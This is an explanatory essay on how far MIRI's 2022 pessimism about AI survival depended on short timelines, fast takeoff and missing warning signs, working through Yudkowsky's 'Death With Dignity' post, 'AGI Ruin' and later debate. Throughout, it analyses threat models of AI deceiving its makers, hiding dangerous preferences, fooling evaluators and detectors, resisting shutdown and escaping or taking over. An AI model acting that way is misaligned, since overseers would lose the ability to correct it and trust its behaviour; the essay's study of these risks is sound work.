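# How far MIRI's 2022 pessimism rested on short timelines, fast takeoff and the absence of warning signs

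## What did MIRI's leaders say in 2022, and how low did they put the odds of survival?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It describes its mission as addressing the most serious hazards of smarter-than-human AI (MIRI, 2024). In 2022 its leaders said publicly that humanity would almost certainly not survive the arrival of such AI.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder and still its best-known researcher, made the bluntest statement. Nate Soares, its executive director, largely shared his view. Rob Bensinger, who handled MIRI's research communications, spent much of the spring of 2022 explaining to readers what the two men meant. Until then, MIRI had worked mostly on technical research. MIRI (2024) wrote in a mission and strategy update that it expected policy and communications to take priority over research.

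MIRI's leaders were talking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and reason across as wide a range of domains as humans can. Alignment means getting a powerful AI to act as its makers intend, though MIRI's leaders often used the word in a minimal sense, calling an AI aligned if it does not kill everyone. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or dangerously capable AI will exist. Takeoff is the transition from AI roughly as capable as humans to AI vastly more capable, and people who expect a fast takeoff think it will take only hours to months. A warning shot is a visible harm or near-miss caused by AI, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to act.

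### The post of April 1, 2022

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate over AI risk takes place. He began by saying that humanity was obviously not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He considered survival out of reach, so he proposed that people instead work on helping humanity die with slightly more dignity.

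Yudkowsky went through the existing efforts and dismissed each one. He said MIRI had not solved alignment but at least knew that it had not. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, hoped to build trustworthy powerful systems out of weaker ones. Yudkowsky said Christiano's schemes had "no chance of working in real life before DeepMind destroys the world" (DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory). Chris Olah was examining the insides of neural networks to work out what they compute. Yudkowsky thought this work would at best let somebody at DeepMind give a highly speculative warning that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators.

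Yudkowsky expected managers to respond to such a warning by asking what they should do about it. The person who raised the alarm would have no answer, because seeing that a system may be planning to kill you does not tell you how to build one that won't. The managers would decide to carry on, reasoning that the evidence is uncertain, that other projects are close behind, and that nothing would help anyway if the pessimists are right, and the troublesome signal would soon disappear.

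Yudkowsky expected DeepMind to build AGI first by default. If DeepMind listened and Anthropic understood the danger too, and both held back, he thought Facebook AI Research would destroy the world "a year(?) later". The post doesn't mention OpenAI, which released ChatGPT that November. But his argument depends less on which companies he named than on the claim that one developer's restraint would delay the outcome only briefly, and the question mark shows that he held even the one-year figure loosely.

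He gave no date for AGI. The closest he came was near the end, where he listed things that "very serious people" would say to comfort a reader, including that AGI is thirty years away and that this is plenty of time to turn things around.

Yudkowsky allowed that his model might be wrong in a way that helped, and wrote that humanity would survive only if this happened and people were in a position to take advantage of it. He thought good surprises were rarer than bad ones, just as an engineer who misunderstands rocketry gets an earlier explosion and seldom a rocket that flies better than planned. He also didn't expect a sharp scare to make people more reasonable.

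The post contains much more assertion than argument, as readers noticed at the time. One of them started a discussion that month, *Convince me that humanity is as doomed by AGI as Yudkowsky* (2022), complaining that the fact that Yudkowsky had tried and failed was not in itself impressive evidence. Yudkowsky published his fuller case, "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", in June.

### Dignity as log odds

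In the post, Yudkowsky measured "dignity" by humanity's log odds of survival. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), and its log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the odds.

On Yudkowsky's measure, a project earns one bit of dignity when it doubles the odds of survival. A project that raises the chance of survival from 0.1 percent to 0.2 percent moves the odds from 1:999 to 1:499, which is almost exactly a doubling. One that raises the chance from about 33 percent to 50 percent moves the odds from 1:2 to 1:1, which is also a doubling. Both projects earn the same dignity, although the first adds a tenth of a percentage point and the second about seventeen points. Going from 0.1 percent to 50 percent takes roughly ten doublings of the odds.

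This explains his odd remark that doubling humanity's chances would take them "from 0% to 0%". Both numbers round to zero, but the second is twice the first. Probability plotted against log odds forms an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom and steepest in the middle. Yudkowsky thought humanity was far down the flat part, where good work barely changes the probability. He wanted people to count bits so that they would keep working without fooling themselves about the likely outcome.

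He had lowered his estimate to near zero over time. He wrote that he had fought hardest, and burned himself out to some degree, when humanity's chance of survival seemed to him around 50 percent.

Log odds are also the natural scale for asking how far an estimate of survival could move back up, because good news multiplies the odds by some factor. If a discovery about AI multiplied the odds of survival by ten, someone who started at 0.1 percent would end up at about 1 percent and still call the situation desperate. Starting at 5 percent, they would end up at about 34 percent, which is a very different outlook. So it matters a lot which small number MIRI's leaders had in mind.

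### Which parts were a joke

The post appeared on April Fool's Day, which left many readers unsure whether to believe any of it. Yudkowsky added to the doubt in the closing questions and answers, where an imaginary reader asks whether the whole thing is a joke. He replies "Why, of course!" but immediately revises this, calling the post a preview of what he might need to say later if matters really became that desperate. When the reader asks which world to believe in, Yudkowsky tells him to work out what is true and consider nothing else.

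Bensinger wrote a comment explaining which parts of the post were jokes, and Yudkowsky and Soares both endorsed it before he posted it. As far as he knew, there were two jokes. One was the title, because believing that the odds are bad is neither a strategy nor a way to stay motivated. The other was the answer about April Fool's Day, which pretends that the rest of the post is a joke. He said that everything else was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views, with no more hyperbole than Yudkowsky normally used, and that the "0%" was colloquial.

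Earlier records support Bensinger. In September 2021 Yudkowsky had told other researchers that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that the best preparation for an unknown miracle was trying to die with more dignity. By "miracle" he meant that his own model would turn out to be wrong in a favorable way. According to MIRI's (2021) summary of the discussion, he thought no specific miracle was likely enough to be worth focusing on. A reader's compilation, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, collects more uses of the phrase from MIRI's conversations that autumn and winter. In several of them, the amount of dignity depends on whether people respond to a visibly misbehaving AI by backing off or by congratulating themselves when the behavior stops. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), a reply to the post, rejects the slogan as demoralizing but treats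 most of the content as serious, because Yudkowsky had said basically all of it on other days.

Bensinger also separated Yudkowsky's opinion from MIRI's. He wrote that a plurality of MIRI's research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, thought the chance of success very low. But he denied that everyone on the research team put it below 5 percent, that MIRI had given up on reducing the risk, or that it would refuse to become more optimistic if things improved. He guessed that the post came about because Yudkowsky and Soares had, over some years, gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier", grown less sure what to do about it, and come to think that franker conversation would help.

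### How low is "near zero"?

When readers asked Bensinger for a number, he said he did not know exactly what "0%" stood for. He took it to mean a chance so low that it is hard to judge how low, and low enough that a lot of progress could still leave it in single-digit percentages. He thought one in a billion was a crazy estimate, and he would not have believed Yudkowsky if Yudkowsky had claimed to hold it. One in 100,000 was much lower than Bensinger's own figure, but not so strange that he suspected a misunderstanding. This leaves open a range from one in 100,000 to 5 percent, which is more than twelve doublings of the odds.

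In an August 2025 exchange, partly reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don't use p(doom)”* (2025), Yudkowsky wrote that the post was about changes in log odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's probability of an AI catastrophe.) However, a New York Times reporter, who profiled him in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), recalled that at their first meeting Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing him at 99.5 percent. That implies odds of survival of about 1:199, but it is a journalist's memory of a spoken remark and a weak guide to what Yudkowsky would have written in April 2022.

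Soares had been more willing to give numbers, and his had gone up and down. According to Bensinger, the Financial Times reported in 2014, before Soares became executive director, that he saw only a 5 percent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. He later raised his estimate of humanity's chances into double digits for a time after a conference in Puerto Rico, because the spirit of cooperation there impressed him and some of the key people seemed to understand the problem. He lowered it again when the political situation worsened and when he decided that those people had understood less than he thought. None of these reasons concerns the technical difficulty of alignment. At least in those years, his opinion of the people involved was enough to change his estimate substantially.

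In 2021 Soares and Bensinger both commented on a report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. In a comment under Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Bensinger wrote that the world looked to him like the kind of world where such a catastrophe happens, unless some exciting surprise intervened. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) put the chance at 77 percent, which he thought a bit too low. This figure isn't directly comparable with the near-zero estimate, because it allows for the possibility that AGI arrives after 2070, while the near-zero estimate is the chance that humanity survives given that AGI has arrived.

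The best evidence of what the rest of MIRI's staff thought is a survey that Bensinger ran in May 2021 and published as *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He sent it to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. One question asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The median answer was 20 percent. The other question asked the same about AI systems failing to do what the people deploying them wanted, and the median answer was 30 percent.

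Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI, and five respondents gave it as their affiliation. Their answers to the second question were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. All five were at least twice the median for the whole survey, but they varied widely. The most hopeful respondent's odds of a good outcome were about twenty-five times those of the least hopeful. The sample is tiny and may be skewed in either direction, and the question covered any drastic loss of value, not only human extinction. Still, it shows that someone could work at MIRI in 2021, know its arguments well, and put the chance of avoiding this kind of failure at one in three.

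The survey also found less pessimism among safety researchers than Bensinger had predicted. In 2017 he had estimated that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at MIRI and four other leading groups would give a probability above 10 percent to a claim close to the first question. Of the 19 respondents from those groups who did technical or strategy research, 11 (58 percent) gave a probability above 10 percent.

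### Where a near-zero estimate can come from

Yudkowsky complained in 2025 that people with the same p(doom) "may have wildly different models" behind it. In his own post, his pessimism rested on theory, a forecast and his judgment of people. He wrote that training an AI to appear friendly will not produce one that stays friendly once its capabilities reach far beyond its training. He predicted that DeepMind or a competitor would get to AGI before anyone's alignment research was ready. His judgment of people was aimed mainly at managers who would hear a warning and find sensible-sounding reasons to ignore it.

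Different evidence bears on each of these. Experiments on how trained systems behave in unfamiliar conditions could undermine the theory but would provide little evidence about the managers. A decade of slower AI progress would count against the forecast but not against the theory. If a government halted a dangerous project after an accident, the judgment about people would look too harsh, but that wouldn't bring anyone closer to knowing how to build a safe system.

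Yudkowsky denied that the problem was primarily social or political, because a laboratory that listened to him would still not know how to align an AGI, and another laboratory would build one soon afterwards. His argument leaves open how much the near-zero estimate depended on short timelines, a sudden takeoff and the absence of useful warnings. Alignment may be so hard that humanity fails on almost any schedule, in which case the forecasts could all be wrong and the estimate would hardly change. Or alignment research may have been progressing too slowly to be ready before AGI, in which case a few more decades, a gradual takeoff or a warning that people heeded should have raised the odds a great deal.

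## Which parts of the argument are forecasts, and which are theory?

Yudkowsky set out his fuller case, in 43 points about why AGI would kill everyone, in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022). He called it a poorly organized list of rants and wrote that the alternative was to publish nothing. In points 1 to 9, he argues that the problem is lethal and that nobody can avoid it by building only weak AI. Points 10 to 36 cover technical difficulties, and points 37 to 43 are about the people working on them.

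Yudkowsky mixes forecasts and theory throughout. In point 26, for example, he repeats one of each from his April post. The theory is that detecting a dangerous plan inside an AI would not teach anyone to build a safe AI, and the forecast is that a less careful laboratory would soon destroy the world anyway. The points fall into five groups, according to the kind of evidence that could prove them wrong.

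| Kind of claim | Points | Main claim | Mixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | 4 | Soon after one developer can build a world-destroying AI, several others can too | 4 also judges the people who run AI laboratories |
| Abruptness | 1, 15 | AI can pass human ability quickly, and many safeguards may then fail together | 1 also claims that human ability is no ceiling; 15 also relies on a theory about evolution |
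| Missing or misleading warnings | 13, 14, 31 | The worst problems appear late, or the AI hides them | All three rely on a theory of how AI would come to deceive |
| Technical theory | 2, 3, 5–12, 16–30, 32–36 | Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI safe, and methods that work on weak AI will break | 5, 6, 7, 11 and 26 assume that rivals follow soon; 12, 21 and 22 arguably assume abruptness; 23 also predicts problems that appear late |
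| People and institutions | 37–43 | The field is not making real progress and has no plan | 38 also assumes that the technical problems are very hard |

Thirty of the 43 points are mainly technical theory, but the count is a poor guide to their weight because some points overlap. Points 28, 29 and 30, for instance, all concern people's inability to check the plans of an AI smarter than they are. Some placements are also debatable, and a reader most concerned with competition between laboratories could reasonably move points 5 to 7 up to the timing row.

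In point 4, Yudkowsky argues that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI. The chips that train AI are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build it. He guesses that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. In point 5, he adds that a cautious developer could build an AI too weak to be dangerous, but this would not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He concludes in point 6 that somebody must use a powerful, aligned AI to perform a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent everyone else from building an unaligned one.

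**Abruptness.** In point 1, Yudkowsky notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. He infers that AGI won't stall at the human level and that events may move too fast for people to react. Point 15 is about human evolution. Natural selection favored whatever left more descendants, and Yudkowsky says human behavior kept serving that end for most of the past 50,000 years. Then contraception and much else arrived very quickly by evolution's standards, and many of the conditions that had kept people's behavior in line with reproduction failed at about the same time. He expected an AI's safeguards to fail together in the same way after a sharp gain in capability.

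In points 13, 14 and 31, Yudkowsky predicts that the evidence needed to warn people will be absent or false. Whether people would ignore good evidence is a separate question. Point 13 concerns the problem that an AI might learn to look more aligned than it is in order to deceive its makers. Yudkowsky supposes that this problem comes about midway in the order in which alignment problems appear, in which case around half of them will first appear after the deception has begun. Point 14 concerns problems that exist only when the danger is real, because an AI can't seriously consider overpowering its creators until it has that option. Point 31 adds that an AI that understands its situation can mislead people about how capable it is.

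The technical theory applies equally whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2090. Developers normally train an AI by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to score better. Point 10 is that they can't do this with outputs that kill them, so they have to train in safe conditions and hope that the good behavior carries over to dangerous ones. Point 16 is that training a system hard toward a precise target doesn't give it that target as its own goal. For example, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people ended up wanting other things. Point 23 is about "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. An AI would do worse at almost any aim if somebody switched it off, so it has a reason to resist.

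Point 23 also relies on experience, because Yudkowsky cites MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) objected that this is weak evidence, because society has spent very little effort on alignment and MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve.

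**People and institutions.** In point 37, Yudkowsky says that young scientists usually start out optimistic and learn from failure how hard their problem is, but they can't learn this way if the first major failure kills everyone. He argues in point 38 that AI safety researchers aren't making real progress and couldn't recognize it if they were, so a billion dollars of extra funding would mostly produce noise. In point 42, he says that nobody has a plan.

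### What the preamble concedes

Before the list, Yudkowsky makes three remarks, numbered −3 to −1. In the first, he takes two theoretical claims for granted. "Orthogonality" means that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and "instrumental convergence" means that most goals give an AI reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. In the second, he says he would accept an AGI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so pointing out that perfect alignment is unnecessary does not answer his argument.

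Yudkowsky concedes that alignment is possible in principle, and even within reach of human science given "100 years to solve it using unlimited retries". He thought that if people had a textbook from a century in the future containing all the simple ideas that really work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

He compares alignment to neural networks, where researchers mostly used a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid for decades before discovering that a much simpler one, which just turns negative numbers into zero, works far better. He expected the solutions to alignment to look about as simple in hindsight, but he expected the people who build the first AGI to lack that hindsight and to be working with the equivalent of sigmoids.

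So Yudkowsky's near-zero estimate applied only to a case in which humanity had limited time and no second chance. He conceded that having both more time and more than one attempt would be enough, which leaves open what would happen if humanity had only one of them. He did not concede, for example, that a century of research followed by a single attempt would be enough.

In point 3, Yudkowsky imagines that people could go back four years and try again every time an AGI destroyed everything, and he says that in a hundred years they would work out which ideas succeed. That would give them 25 attempts, each ending in a catastrophe that the researchers survived and remembered. This is very different from a hundred years of ordinary research before anyone builds AGI.

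### Time and retries

At the end of point 4, Yudkowsky writes that a time limit with unlimited safe retries on the full-powered system would be a terrible threat by historical standards, and so would a single critical try with unlimited time. Together with the preamble, this covers all four combinations of the two constraints.

| | Unlimited safe retries | One critical try |
|---|---|---|
| **Ample time** | Human science could probably solve it | A grave threat by historical standards |
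| **A time limit** | A grave threat by historical standards | The situation Yudkowsky thought humanity was in |

*Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, by another writer, also says that limited time and having only one chance would each make alignment very difficult.

A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, illustrated the difference with an asteroid heading for Earth. If people can send a mission to deflect it, observe the result and send another, the asteroid imposes a time limit, and the number of tries depends on how fast they work. If they are relying on a shield close to Earth, they can't see how well it works until the asteroid arrives, however early they finish it. More years would allow more attempts at deflection, but would only improve the chance of getting the shield's design right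 beforehand.

Yudkowsky gave no probability of survival for either of the intermediate cases, and "a grave threat" could mean a 2 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. But he did indicate in 2022 that the lack of retries mattered more than the lack of time, writing in point 3 that practically all of the real lethality comes from having to get things right on the first sufficiently critical try.

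The time limit in point 4 also has little to do with when AGI arrives. Yudkowsky's two years begin when the leading developer reaches a dangerous level of capability and end when several others have caught up, so the point would be the same whether the leader got there in 2030 or 2090. The list gives no date for AGI. A timeline comes in only through the preamble, where he writes that humanity is not on course to solve these problems in time. That requires AGI to arrive before the solutions do, but not by any particular date.

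Yudkowsky's figures for the gap between the leader and its rivals are loose too. He uses six months in point 5, six months to three years in point 6, and two years in points 11 and 26. This variation doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that rivals catch up before the leader has made its own AI safe enough to use. A lasting halt could undermine it, and Yudkowsky allowed that stopping both hardware and software progress worldwide would remove the time limit. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a LessWrong post revisiting the list, took point 4 to mean that nobody can hold AGI off for a very long time, though a treaty would help drastically.

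### The first critical try

Point 3 defines the first critical try as the first time anyone operates an AI so intelligent that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that can design tiny self-replicating machines, get onto the internet and pay someone to assemble the ingredients. Another can manipulate people as if they were machinery and has some way to communicate with them. A third can break into enough computers to build something smarter than itself.

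These examples all involve an AI with a certain level of ability and a way to use it. The definition of a critical try doesn't include a date or a speed. If an AI took ten years to kill everyone and nobody could stop it at any stage, switching it on would still have been a critical try. Rapid self-improvement is one way for an AI to reach the threshold, but only some of the examples involve it.

Yudkowsky made the separation explicit four years later in *Irretrievability*. Among the "curses" that make engineering projects prone to failure, he lists ruin, meaning a failure that rules out another attempt, separately from rapidity. He complains that people take "you only get one shot" to mean that a superintelligence would win instantly through "foom", slang for runaway self-improvement.

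In one of his examples, the failure developed very slowly. NASA's Mars Observer probe flew for 330 days and fell silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors had been leaking past a valve and collecting in the feed lines for eleven months, and that they exploded when the engine restarted. The engineers couldn't use that time to fix the problem, because they didn't know about the leak and couldn't get to the probe.

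Speed matters more in his other main example, the Maginot Line, the fortifications France built against Germany from 1929. French commanders expected an invading army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans got through fast enough to defeat that plan. Yudkowsky thinks the war was one-shot because a defeated France could not try again, and that speed was an additional problem.

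A reader with a background in control theory suggested that the important comparison is between how quickly a system goes off course and how quickly people can correct it, which seems a fair amendment. The first critical try doesn't require events to unfold at any particular speed, but a slow disaster is irretrievable only if correction is even slower or impossible. The 2026 essay is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky would have said in 2022, because he wrote it after years of argument over this issue. But the definition in point 3 already described a threshold and didn't mention speed.

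*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) points out that a critical try need not be alarming. Sipping from a bottle of water is one, since the water might contain deadly poison and the drinker couldn't learn from the mistake. People don't worry because the chance is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at hard things on the first attempt, such as the Moon landing, because they have learned enough from similar situations where less is at stake. Carlsmith therefore treats "we can't learn enough beforehand" as a separate claim, and much of the fear depends on it.

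He also asks whether there has to be a critical try. He ties the idea to a "decisive strategic advantage", which roughly means that an AI could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People might keep any single AI from gaining one if power stays widely spread during the takeoff and defenses keep improving. Preventing a group of AIs from gaining one together would be harder, because people will probably need some powerful AIs to restrain the others. AIs could also disempower people by seizing power separately, and timing matters directly in that case. If two AIs escape human control six months apart, people have time to deal with the first before the second escapes, but they may not if the escapes are days apart.

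A gradual and dispersed takeoff could therefore remove some kinds of critical try, so the argument depends partly on a forecast. But Carlsmith thought that if AI development continued unabated, some set of AIs would probably eventually be able to take over by coordinating.

### The gap between the last safe system and the first dangerous one

Suppose a developer has an AI that behaves well and could not kill everyone if it tried, but the next version could. The developer would be wrong to rely on the older version's good behavior as evidence about the next one only if something that affects the AI's behavior changes between the two, and tests on the older version don't enable the developer to allow for that change. The length of time between the versions doesn't matter in itself.

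A large jump in intelligence would easily do this, since the new system would think in ways that nobody had examined. But a small step might be enough. Yudkowsky's comparison is that watching how someone handles ten dollars doesn't tell you whether to trust them with a billion. The person is no smarter than before, but they can tell when stealing becomes worth it. Similarly, an AI only slightly more capable than its predecessor might be the first that could expect to win. The change in its opportunities has to be large, but that change can come at the end of a long series of small improvements.

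The small-step version needs another assumption, however. If the two systems are nearly identical, the older one probably had the same dangerous preferences, and the developer had a chance to find them by looking inside it or giving it a fake opportunity to escape. The argument then requires either that the AI successfully conceals its preferences, or that somebody runs a more powerful system even though the developer has found them and can't fix them. So failure is near-certain only if there is an abrupt jump, successful concealment, or people who carry on despite what they know. Each of these is at least partly a forecast, but not of when AGI will arrive.

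Sam Marks, an alignment researcher who joined the discussion of the 2026 essay, described the risk as spread over many levels of capability. Each level carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and work done with weaker AIs can reduce that chance. If humanity must get through ten critical steps, each with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, it survives all of them about 35 percent of the time. Survival would fall to half a percent if each of the ten steps had about a 41 percent chance of disaster, or if there were only one step, with a 99.5 percent chance.

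Dividing the transition into smaller steps therefore makes it safe only if each step is much less dangerous than a single leap would be. That depends on how much developers can learn from one step that still applies to the next. Another participant in the discussion called this a quantitative disagreement that Yudkowsky's essay could not settle, which seems right. Failed space probes prove that careful testing can miss a fatal flaw, but we can't infer from them how often it will. Viking 1, another of his examples of an unfixable probe, had worked on Mars for six years before a faulty software update cut off contact.

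### Does the theory assume a sudden jump?

Christiano accepted that humanity has to get alignment right on the first critical try. He said Yudkowsky often slid from this to the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand, a claim Christiano rejected. Some readers of the 2026 essay called this a misrepresentation, because Yudkowsky's question had always been whether people could learn *enough*. Another reader checked the 2022 text and judged Christiano's description a mild exaggeration. In point 3 Yudkowsky grants that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems, but elsewhere in the list he is extremely negative about its value.

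Christiano's more damaging objection concerns points 10 and 12, where Yudkowsky says that methods developed on weak AI must survive a drastic change of conditions when AI becomes highly intelligent. Christiano replied that no foreseeable way of building AI requires such a leap, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. If he is right, some of the technical theory depends on a forecast that AI will become highly intelligent abruptly.

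*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* makes the same objection with actual models as examples. The methods that developers used on GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. Developers only have to manage the change from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then the change to the next model, and so on at an increasing pace. The post adds that the sharp gain Yudkowsky expected had not yet come, although laboratories were already using AI heavily in their own research. The timing of that gain will determine how much alignment work people can get out of AI first.

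One commenter answered that this may work for current models and still fail for an AI able to work against its overseers. After each increase in the AI's intelligence, developers would be relying on it not to do anything drastic before they had updated their defenses. A reply under *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, a post about the later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, argues more generally that people can observe and learn from their failures before the threshold, but that a failure after it kills the observers. Moving continuously between the two situations "does not change the need to generalize across them".

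This is a good answer to anyone who thinks gradual progress removes the threshold, but it is weaker against Christiano, who agreed that there was a threshold and doubted that conditions before and after it would differ so much.

Point 21 is open to a similar objection. It concludes that "capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far", where generalizing means continuing to work in situations unlike those in training. The word "once" suggests a stage at which an AI's abilities suddenly apply far more widely than before, which Soares called the sharp left turn. The main evidence is human evolution, which Yudkowsky also uses in point 15 to argue for sharp gains. But if abilities broaden gradually, developers can correct an AI's aims at every stage, which natural selection could not do for humans.

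Christiano thought animal breeding was a better comparison than natural selection for this reason. He expected that people would quite likely be friendly and willing to accept correction, across the present range of human behavior, if breeders had deliberately selected them for those traits. He thought that careful and continuous breeding might plausibly stop working only far beyond current human abilities.

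The best reply to the objection is Yudkowsky's explanation, in point 21, of why capabilities and alignment differ. Training corrects an AI's false beliefs about the world because they make its predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a wrong goal if the AI behaves well in every situation its trainers test. This could be true whether the AI improved over thirty years or over a weekend.

A gradual takeoff gives people more chances to correct an AI's goal, but they have to be able to see that the goal is wrong. Yudkowsky gives separate reasons to doubt that they could. An AI can earn good scores by fooling the people who give them (point 18), human judges make systematic errors that the AI will learn (point 20), and training an AI against a detector of bad thoughts partly teaches it to have bad thoughts that are harder to detect (point 27). If those claims are right, the conclusion of point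 21 holds even if takeoff is gradual. If people can usually see what is wrong with a system slightly weaker than the dangerous one, and can fix it, the conclusion depends on takeoff being sudden.

MIRI's supporters have sometimes made a rapid jump past human intelligence a basic premise of the argument. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a later restatement of the case that leaves aside specific technical problems to focus on "the basics", begins with the claim that AGI is likely to vastly outperform human intelligence "immediately (or very quickly)". A critic commenting on *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of MIRI's position, argued that its overall outlook relied on a very fast takeoff. If people had three years to work with nearly human-level AGI before it became obviously superintelligent, the critic wrote, the likelihood of an AI takeover would be far more complicated to judge.

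## How soon did MIRI's leaders expect dangerous AI?

Yudkowsky gives no date for AGI in either of his 2022 posts, so readers have to infer his and his colleagues' timelines from older texts, few of which contain a number.

### Dates on the record before 2021

The only exact year is 2020. Yudkowsky, then a teenager, wrote in 1999 that this was the most realistic date for a "seed AI transcendence", in which an AI improves itself far past human intelligence. He wanted it sooner, and had a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005" at a science fiction convention. He recounts both self-critically in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), a long imaginary dialogue about forecasting. He adds that he now moves his estimated dates slightly later, because events seem to run slower than he expects.

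According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its research staff thought AGI before 2035 was moderately more likely than they had a year or two earlier. They had no consensus, but their combined estimate still put a "medium-to-high probability" on nobody having developed AGI by, for example, 2035. That phrase is imprecise, but it suggests a median not much before 2035.

The staff had several reasons for the change. Money and talent were flowing into AI, the leading research groups had made AGI their stated goal, and those groups were starting to look profitable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, had gone within months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best, without any large new idea. MIRI concluded that AI needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs than it had thought to rival people in other fields. It decided to keep some new research private,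 partly because publishing it could hasten AGI and leave less time for alignment work.

The adult Yudkowsky came closest to giving a date in a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan. Caplan (2017) published the terms in January of that year. He paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the Earth's surface then, or if someone deliberately destroys the world with an AI under their control. Because the bet is about extinction, Yudkowsky would still owe the $200 if AGI were built in 2028 but had killed nobody by 2030.

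In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander described this as Yudkowsky giving 50-50 odds on 2030, "albeit not totally seriously". The 50 percent figure is right only if money in hand in 2017 is worth no more than the same inflation-adjusted sum in 2030. Someone who could earn 3 percent a year above inflation would break even if the chance of doom were about 27 percent. At 5.5 percent a year, they would break even if there were no chance of doom. Caplan saw the bet mainly as a wager that real interest rates would stay below that level.

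Yudkowsky explained his motive in a comment under Caplan's post. In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each, one of them because he underestimated AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol. Caplan kept winning his own bets, so Yudkowsky tried to exploit Caplan's luck by betting him that the world would end. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", although he noticed that survival until 2030 had felt like the most he could reasonably ask for. This suggests that he took an end before 2030 seriously, but not that he thought it more likely than not.

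### How Cotra turned brains into a date

Yudkowsky's fullest discussion of timelines is an attack on a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a senior researcher at Open Philanthropy. In 2020 Open Philanthropy asked her to estimate when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She put the chance at 10 percent by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

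Cotra's biological anchors method compares the computation needed to train such an AI with the computation a developer could afford in a given year, both measured in FLOPs, or single steps of arithmetic. She estimated how large a neural network would have to be to match a human brain and how many examples it would need to learn from, then calculated the total computation needed for training.

Nobody knew which biological comparison was the right one, so Cotra used several and took a weighted average. Some of her anchors start from the computation that a human brain performs, and they vary with how far ahead the AI has to plan, from seconds to years. The most demanding anchor is all the computation that animals' nervous systems have performed in the course of evolution. (For this she could ignore every animal except nematode worms as a rounding error.)

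She then projected how much computation a developer could afford. That amount would grow as companies spent more, chips got cheaper and researchers found more efficient algorithms, which let a developer do more with the same hardware. Multiplying the three growth rates gives the growth in "effective" computation.

OpenAI used about 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020. As a rough illustration, if transformative AI needs a trillion times as much, and effective computation grows by a factor of 3.6 every year, roughly the rate Cotra expected, it would take log(10¹²) / log(3.6), or about 22 years, to arrive, which gives 2042. Cotra's median was later, partly because she assumed a limit on how far algorithms could improve.

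### Why Yudkowsky called it a trick

Yudkowsky opens *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* with an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, speaking in 1988. The real Moravec had estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive with them. He was nearly right about the computers, which reached it in 2008.

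Yudkowsky argues that the date of AGI depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. He thinks Moravec went wrong because he had a graph of only the first. Measuring a brain doesn't supply the other two, because evolution used computation very differently from the way engineers will. A brain also runs on about 20 watts, but that is no reason to forecast AGI for the year when a computer could draw 20 watts.

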